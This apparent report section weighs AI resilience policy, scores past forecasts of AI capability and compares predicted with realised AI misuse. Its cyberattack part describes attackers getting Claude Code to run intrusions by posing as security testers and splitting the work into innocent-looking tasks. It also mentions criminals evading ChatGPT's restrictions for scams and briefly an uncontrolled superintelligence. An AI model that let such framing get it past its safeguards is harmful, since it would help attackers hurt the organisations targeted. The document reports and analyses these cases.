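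They do accept some restrictions that buy time, such as testing models before release. How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders can act. Three months may be enough for a software company to repair the flaws that a new model has found, but not for a town to replace the computers in its water plant. Resilience and a short delay can therefore work together, and the disagreement is over nonproliferation as a long-term strategy.

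### Why governments underinvest, and "radical optionality"

Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way government works, especially in the United States, for underinvestment in resilience. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and utilities to act, but American policymaking has accumulated too many procedures and too many people who can block a decision. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone, and more satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

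This explanation also counts against their proposal. They reject nonproliferation partly because it would need unprecedented international cooperation, but resilience also needs a kind of cooperation that they say the US government is bad at. Partial success helps more with resilience, though. A hospital that hardens its systems is safer even if other hospitals do nothing, whereas one leaked model can defeat a ban that everyone else obeys.

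Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the ability to regulate AI before anyone knows what regulation it needs. They assume that AI could transform the world within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did; that nobody knows what it will be able to do; that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and that capable institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparation. This preparation includes hiring experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems. An abandoned Biden administration rule would have required such reports from about five companies, each of which would have had to send an email every few months.

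They also want rules that regulators can update easily. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

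Winter and Bullock defend unlimited spending by arguing that, with so much at stake, even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. But almost any measure would pass this test, so the argument doesn't help a government decide what to do first, and they say themselves that experts are hard to hire. They leave out broader emergency powers because they recognize that agencies might use new powers badly. Their plan would therefore do more to improve what officials know in a crisis than to expand what they can order. It also adds a little nonproliferation to resilience, because protecting model weights from theft keeps capabilities in fewer hands.

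### Shocks nobody has met before

Torchbearer Community objects that civilization is robust only to shocks it has already faced, because its defenses rely on conditions that have always held and that nobody thinks to check. For example, in 1996 Abbott launched ritonavir, an effective HIV drug. Two years later a new crystal form appeared that would not dissolve, so the capsules stopped working. Each new crystal seeded more, and staff probably carried traces from a plant in Chicago to one in Italy, until neither plant could make the original form.

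Abbott recovered by developing a gel capsule, though this took years and hundreds of millions of dollars. It had presumably not set aside its chemists or its money for this particular problem. General resources like these are the best answer to the objection, although they may work slowly.

Defenses also differ in how much foresight they require. A vaccine protects against one disease, while filtering the air protects against most airborne germs. An offline copy of a hospital's records helps whether a criminal, a flood or a careless update destroyed the originals. But if someone has been quietly altering the records for months, the copy will contain those changes too. People planning for resilience must therefore know what has to keep working and roughly how it could fail. This takes some foresight, though less than predicting who or what will cause the failure.

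### Harms with no recovery

Marchant and Stevens draw on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trial and error makes people safer than avoiding risk does. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and Marchant and Stevens accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. They would therefore allow work on more contagious flu viruses only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. In 2024, 38 researchers gave a similar warning about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognize such organisms, and nobody could retrieve them once they had spread.

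By this standard, a government that relies mainly on resilience to AI has already predicted that AI's likely harms are recoverable. Marchant and Stevens made that prediction in 2017, when they put AI in the resilience cell of their table. Someone who expects irreversible harm from AI could accept their scheme but move AI to the precaution cell.

For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. These measures would work whether or not attackers use AI. They are meant to prevent attacks, so they count as resilience only in Kapoor and Narayanan's broad sense.

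The two have less to offer against a superintelligence that escapes human control, a danger they consider speculative. They concede that their fourth group of measures, which includes open model releases, could make such a system harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could only stop further releases, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

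### Slow defenses and fast capabilities

Resilience may also come too late. If a dangerous capability becomes widely available within months, a defense that takes years to build will be ready only if someone started building it long before. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Cotra, accept that slow adoption holds back hospitals more than attackers.

Winter and Bullock see these delays as a reason to start immediately, and Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation would gain only a few months, which is little help to a project that needs several years. AI can also speed up some defenses. For example, Google found more flaws in open-source software after adding language models to its fuzzing tools. But a city cannot harden everything at once, and to decide whether to start with the water plant or the hospital, it needs some idea of what AI will first enable attackers to do.

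## Have forecasts of AI capability been right?

A forecast of AI capability can be right about the field (AI will become very good at mathematics), the date (by 2026) or the level (good enough to prove what mathematicians could not). Critics of forecasting usually cite wrong dates and levels, and they have plenty of examples. The case for naming fields in advance needs only the field to be right, but a wrong date can still do harm. A city that relies on a forecast to choose between protecting its water plant and its hospital could protect the hospital five years too late.

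When a score is rising, a forecast that is too low for a given month also puts progress too late, so errors about level are hard to separate from errors about date.

### The 2021 contest and its sequel

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who later wrote the forecast for 2030, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on four benchmarks, or standard tests. He explains in *AI forecasting one year in* that such forecasters typically earn more when their probabilities are more accurate.

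When the forecasts were made, the best model solved about 7 percent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), many of them thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual figure was 50.3 percent. They had not expected AI to solve half of MATH until 2025, so their four-year forecast was off by about three years. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model scored 67.5 percent. They overestimated progress in one area, the resistance of image classifiers to deliberately altered pictures.

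Steinhardt had been surprised too, and in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* compares them with those of other groups. The best MATH score, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4 percent, at the 66th. Grey and Segerie present these results as more evidence of underestimation. That is fair for the professional forecasters, but after one bad miss, Steinhardt had corrected his forecasts to expect faster progress, and the MATH result was slightly below what he expected.

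The forecasts in an older survey were more accurate on average than on particular milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates that 352 AI researchers had predicted for 32 milestones six years earlier, and judged them "just right" overall. By then AI could write a high-school essay but could not fold laundry. Experts surveyed in mid-2022 had thought such an essay was still years away, but ChatGPT wrote one within months.

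### What people expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts 421 people made for 2025 in a survey. The respondents were mostly junior, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better than people, so this group should have been the most likely to overestimate AI progress.

| Benchmark | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
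|---|---|---|---|
| **RE-Bench** (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| **Cybench** (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| **OSWorld** (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| **FrontierMath** (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, except for a bad one on Cybench. The FrontierMath figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score to 24 percent and some respondents knew it. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 27 points, but the actual gain was 47. If progress was steady, AI reached the level forecast for December in about seven months. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents did not extrapolate the trend, and that others thought companies would be too embarrassed to report high hacking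 scores.

The forecasters did worse on questions about the world outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that benchmarks dominate forecasting exercises because the questions need unambiguous answers. People therefore write questions about narrow skills, such as passing exams, and then read too much into the answers, even though someone who predicts a model's exam score perfectly may have no idea whether it will replace a lawyer.

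The respondents' most serious miss was giving a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were correct. But they underestimated how much a model could help people with basic training, which the rating also covered. The question was partly about OpenAI's caution, however, because a company may raise its rating without proof of danger.

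### Which way the errors ran

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to agree about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated the pace of AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

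Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

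Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of AI capability went out of date in weeks. She predicted the "time horizon" of the best model at the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes successfully half the time. The best figure was then about five hours, and her median forecast for December was 24. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written in March, she reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours and calls her forecast "much too conservative". But the 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model may have hardly improved on the old one or may already have passed her optimistic case for December.

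Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65 percent of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap when he compares extrapolated time horizons with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work and 41 times too long for Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, he puts the ratios at 111 and 114.

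Todd and Naam can both be right. AI has improved on tidy tasks faster than most people expected, but it has done less well at messy work than its results on tidy tasks seemed to suggest. The risk of misuse therefore depends on which kind of task an attacker faces. Staying unnoticed in a hospital's network for a month is messy work, unlike breaking into a computer in a competition.

Almost all these errors were about how soon AI would improve and how good it would get. The people whose Cybench forecasts were too low knew that AI was learning to hack. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, similarly describes its misses as "Timing, more than direction". In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong after a year, but by 2022 chips were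 at the center of American export controls. A forecaster who is allowed to be late can claim a lot of successes this way, so the excuse is acceptable only when the original prediction was specific, as this one was.

### AI against expert forecasters

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Evidence from that year supported this prediction. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions and found that the models seemed to beat the average crowd but did significantly worse than experts.

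Since 2024, Metaculus has run a more direct comparison between a team of the best bots and a team of professional forecasters, or Pros, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organizers hide the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. To score a yes-or-no question, they divide the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiply the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did, and zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the latest figures.

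| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up with the Pros within a year of mid-2025, when extrapolating this series would have suggested that they were getting worse. In spring 2026 the Pros won on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The best individual forecasters are still human, and in the summer four of the ten Pros outscored every bot.

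A second comparison reached a similar result, though its method is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from the company Cassi, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

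*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to nearly every part of this. It says that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss and revise theirs. It also argues that many of the questions matter to no decision-maker, and that the AI systems may just be repeating market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

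The point about prices is serious, but it counts against the humans too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entrants on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, and found none that beat the market price it had been given, after correcting for the number of tests. The market questions therefore cannot show that Cassi's system forecasts better than people, because neither has been shown to forecast better than a program that copies the market price. The Metaculus results are better evidence, since they come from new questions and live human opponents. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as showing that Pros lead "by a large margin", but that stopped being true in 2026.

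The Forecasting Research Institute successfully forecast when AI models would reach parity with superforecasters. In October 2025, its paper *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months, and the institute projected parity for late 2026. An update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the date at November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity was announced in July 2026, four months before the central estimate and well inside the range. In the same period, the statistician Nate Silver had guessed 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen, who is agnostic about AI's long-term effects, correctly said one to two years.

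In April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting. Events have not yet falsified this, although *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says they are already doing so. A tie is what one would expect if both sides had reached the limit set by irreducible error, but also if AI were still improving and had only just reached the human level. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues for the second explanation. It points out that an observer in 1980 would have placed the limit at professional pundits, and one in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and both would have been wrong.

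The next few seasons should help to decide between them. The 95 percent interval for spring 2026 was about 3.6 points either side of the result, so one season of that size would be enough to establish an observed lead of five points. A one-point lead would take roughly 1,300 questions, or 13 such seasons, and Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably say that so small an edge isn't meaningful. Their prediction will look doubtful if the bots go five points ahead and stay there. They will have been right about the floor if the bots get much better at everything else but stay near zero here. The questions would also need to include more geopolitics, because the tournaments mix elections with sport, company results and the weather.

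Forecasting contests also leave out much of what a government wants to know. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when researchers tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

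### Persuasion against self-interest

Hardly anyone has tested the companion prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters most of the time when it had personal information about its opponents. The researchers measured how far people's stated agreement moved after a short online debate. People can change a stated opinion without acting against their interests, so the trial does not test the prediction.

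*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were offered a bonus for persuading others. Participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while either Claude or a person tried to steer them toward the right answer or a wrong one. Claude succeeded more often in both directions, and some participants earned less because they listened to it.

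However, they thought they were choosing the right answer and did not know they were acting against their interests. The trial counts against the prediction if the prediction covers people who have been deceived about their interests, as happens in most fraud, but does not test it if it covers only people who know what they stand to lose. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants with a small incentive, while Kapoor and Narayanan were talking about trained persuaders.

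So neither trial strictly tests what they predicted. A fair test would give participants a sum worth keeping, say $200, and let an experienced fundraiser or salesman and an AI system each try to talk them out of it, with equal time and the same information. An ethics board might allow that, but not anything much closer to the dangerous cases. There is also no official data series to follow. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracks, which left Epoch AI unable to score the survey's question about it.

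### Mathematics and software in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics is large enough to see without a delicate test. In the spring, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from work with Claude, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The episode shows how far AI has come since it failed half of a high-school competition. It doesn't show that the problem was beyond people, because a separate proof of a more general version, made without AI, was reported the same day.

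Forecasters badly underestimated how soon AI would solve a Millennium Problem. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance of it happening that year. But the event was a known unknown, since they had already thought of it. The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts, had asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about the Millennium Problems a year earlier, as LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records.

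The criteria correctly picked out mathematics, which Sotala and Steinhardt both named years ahead. Steinhardt gave even odds that a model could outdo a median professor by 2030, a forecast that now looks modest. Software is almost as good a case, since both writers named it and the scores on Cybench and Cotra's time horizons support the forecast. The tasks that lagged, such as folding laundry, are ones the criteria rate as slow.

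However, the criteria are almost no help in predicting the year a capability will arrive. Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified both have automatic tests of success, but AI scored 20 points above the median forecast on Cybench and seven points below it on SWE-Bench Verified.

### Do abilities appear without notice?

The claim that AI's abilities are emergent, which Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to Thompson, has a technical source in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, models scored near zero at several sizes, then improved sharply at larger ones.

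Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. If a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
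| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scores that give credit only for complete answers stay flat for a long time and then jump, while scores that count correct digits improve steadily. Schaeffer and his coauthors found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

This removes much of the mystery, but some danger remains. An attack on a computer has to work from beginning to end, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to the victim. Testers should also measure the individual steps, where progress shows earlier, though they can only do this if they know what the steps are.

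Showing afterwards that a curve was smooth is also easier than predicting it. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Snell and colleagues tried to predict such abilities in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size, and used the shift to estimate when ordinary models would acquire it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If scale grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months.

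A new training method can make this kind of extrapolation fail. Grey and Segerie describe ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best language models improved only from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024. Then o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5 percent. That jump looks sudden under any scoring rule. But the puzzles had been public for years, and researchers had built them because they expected a model to solve them someday, so the jump was in an ability they had already named.

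### What would count against the lists

All this evidence can cover only abilities that survey organizers thought to ask about. Forecasters might score perfectly on every question and still miss the year's most dangerous development because nobody had asked about it.

A dangerous ability in a field that no published list had named would count as a failure of foresight. An example would be models that could start bank runs with a few well-timed messages, if no list had mentioned finance or anything close to it. A fair test would require someone to collect the lists and settle their wording beforehand, because a prediction as vague as "AI will be good at everything" can never be wrong, and "cybersecurity" hardly can be. A second group, who had not seen the lists, would choose the year's most serious new abilities from incident reports and developers' own tests. A third group would compare those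 abilities with the lists.

One unmatched ability would show only that the lists are incomplete, which their defenders already accept. Three unmatched out of ten would count heavily against the lists, because a government following them would not have been watching for nearly a third of the abilities. Ten matches out of ten would be encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the lists missed a quarter of all dangerous abilities, and each were an independent draw, all ten would still match about one time in 18.

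## Predicted and realised misuse of AI

Misuse here means harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system, and a predicted misuse counts as realised once it has happened outside a test. Forecasting misuse partly involves predicting what people will do, since somebody has to want the harm and carry out the steps that the AI system cannot. Experts have published such forecasts for long enough that one can compare them with events.

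### Four sets of predictions

In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met for a workshop at the University of Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the conclusions a year later. It covered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, a period that ended in early 2023.

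*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted misuse from general properties of AI systems. If a program does a task more cheaply than a person, more people can afford an attack that includes the task, and if they can copy the program, they can attack more often. One of the paper's examples was spear phishing, which means tricking someone with a message tailored to them. Ordinary phishing makes money despite a tiny success rate because the criminal sends the same message to many people. A tailored message works better but takes skilled research, so criminals have had to choose between tailoring their messages and sending them widely. Automating the research would let them do both.

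Brundage and colleagues also wrote scenarios, including one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry. They said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, that some might never happen, and that people would invent malicious uses nobody had foreseen.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a fairly coherent page of text. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It adds that there may be others the company could not yet anticipate. The EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up.

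That same month, 31 people from universities, business, the police and other public bodies attended a workshop that University College London had organized on crimes that AI might enable over the next 15 years. They rated each crime for harm, profit to the criminal, ease of carrying it out and difficulty of stopping it. The organizers then combined the ratings:

score = min(ease + difficulty of stopping, harm + profit)

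Each crime's score is the lower of its two sums, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. For example, an easy but nearly harmless crime with sums of 2 and −1 scores −1. Audio and video impersonation ranked first, according to The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020). Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime* lists five others of high concern: using driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

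*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, focused its discussion of misuse on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. ChatGPT had been public for a year by then, so some of the misuse described in the paper was already happening.

### A scorecard

The table shows the status of the main predictions as of December 2026. The classifications are judgments, and a reader could reasonably classify several entries differently.

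| Harm | Who described it beforehand | Class |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud by imitated voice or video** | Brundage and colleagues, London workshop | Predicted and happened |
| **Tailored phishing** | Brundage and colleagues, London workshop | Predicted and happened |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Already happening in 2017; later warnings mention blackmail | Predicted and happened, with the emphasis elsewhere |
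| **Misuse of text generators by unskilled people** | OpenAI | Happened later than predicted |
| **Hacking done mostly by AI** | Brundage and colleagues, UK government | Happened later than the 2018 prediction |
| **Election deception** | Brundage and colleagues, UK government | Much smaller so far |
| **Automated influence campaigns** | All four | Happened, with less reach than expected |
| **Attacks with robots or driverless vehicles** | Brundage and colleagues, London workshop | Not so far |
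| **AI-assisted biological attack** | UK government | Not so far |
| **Chatbots that worsen mental distress** | A few specialists | Happened, little predicted |

Ordinary drones have done a great deal of damage, and armies now use some drones that steer themselves for part of a flight. There seems to be no documented case of a terrorist using a driverless car as a weapon, but the London workshop's prediction covers the 15 years to 2034, so it could still come true.

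### Fraud and sexual images

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) saw no obvious reason why an imitated voice could not become indistinguishable from a real one. In March 2019 criminals telephoned a British energy company, apparently using AI software to imitate the chief executive of its parent company, and got it to transfer €220,000. The paper also said that chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. This was a year after the paper's five-year forecast period ended, although "eventually" did not specify a date.

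Less spectacular fraud has also followed the predicted pattern. Maras (2026), in *AI Crime*, describes how criminals get round the restrictions on commercial systems such as ChatGPT and use them to make fake websites that collect personal information, and to write scripts for investment scams that begin by winning the victim's trust. The 2018 scenarios included chatbots that win trust through long conversations.

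Nobody knows what share of fraud uses AI. Systematic data are scarce, as Bengio and colleagues found, and the victim of a persuasive email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues predicted that tailored attacks would become more common relative to crude ones. This important part of their prediction remains untested because checking it requires figures for both.

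Sexual deepfakes are older than any of the four documents. In late 2017, someone using the name "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. In 2019, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were nonconsensual pornography. But the 2018 scenario for fabricated video concerned state leaders who appear to make inflammatory remarks. The organizers of the London workshop used blackmail with deepfake video as an example, and the UK government mentioned sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images.

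The experts foresaw the technology and some of the crimes, but gave more prominence to political and financial misuse than to harm to women and children, who make up most of the victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year 2026. A school that had read only about fake speeches by presidents would have been badly prepared for a pupil who used an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

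### Elections

Worries about elections peaked in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held them. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Before Taiwan's election, a deepfake video showed US congressman Rob Wittman promising military support for a Taiwanese party.

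These cases fit the predictions, but they were fewer and had less apparent effect than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a speech. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

AI was much more visible in the US midterms of November 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 level and that about 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. This implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mostly because the 2024 figure was so small.

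Spending on AI-generated ads is also a poor measure of deception. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including a monologue that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it. That figure would include harmless omissions, such as a missing label on a generated sunset, as well as harmful ones, such as a missing label on a deepfake like the Texas monologue. To measure deception, someone would have to identify the videos that show a real person doing something that never happened, then find out how many viewers believed them.

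"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted anonymous fabrications and personalized messages to voters in swing districts. Much of the AI election content in 2026 was ordinary advertising paid for by known political groups. The paper predicted the technology well but was less accurate about who would use it. Election deception stays in the "much smaller" class because there is still no good evidence that AI fakes changed a national result. This classification could change if researchers find large effects in the 2026 data.

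### Influence campaigns and the GPT-2 warning

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is one of the few that were later checked by the people who issued them. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how they monitored online forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. They looked separately for curious amateurs, people who could program a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for governments.

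The amateurs talked about misusing GPT-2, apparently because news coverage had given them the idea, but this talk had declined by the time OpenAI released a larger version in May. Some people still discussed using it for spam and phishing, though nobody in the forums seemed to be writing code to do so. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less capable groups was less immediate than OpenAI had thought, but admitted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI released the full model nine months after the first announcement.

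OpenAI also said in 2019 that the danger might become more serious once somebody offered an easy interface for producing text in bulk, because unskilled people would then be able to misuse language models, although it was hard to predict when. ChatGPT provided an easy interface in November 2022, though not one designed for bulk text. OpenAI was therefore right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about which model would enable them. The 2019 warning would count as a false alarm if it were scored on GPT-2 alone, but as a success that came about four years early if it were scored on language models in general.

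Influence campaigns now use such models regularly. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two of them, as The Record reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

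In 2019 OpenAI correctly said that the technology was reducing the cost of fake content. But a campaign also needs people to read and believe that content, and making text cheaper does little to provide an audience. The more successful parts of both operations relied on an office with real employees and on outlets that already had readers. However, OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could be larger without appearing in any such report.

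### Cyberattacks

Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. They cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62 percent of respondents expected such an attack within a year. They predicted that attackers would use AI, on its own or together with people, to choose targets, avoid detection and react to what the target does.

The clearest match between predicted and actual misuse came in 2025. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers pretended to be employees of a security firm carrying out tests, and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped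 in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases. Claude's errors, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret, sometimes hindered them.

This was more than two years after the deadline set in 2018. But the UK government had predicted in 2023, without giving a date, that AI systems might carry out their own attacks, and this happened within about two years. Earlier attacks by AI may also have gone unrecognised. As Brundage and colleagues pointed out, investigators who find a successful attack may be unable to tell whether AI, a person or a simple script was responsible.

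They also imagined AI becoming good at finding software flaws. In their story, large companies first use it to repair their own products. A year or two later, criminals adopt it and release a program that infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to recover their data.

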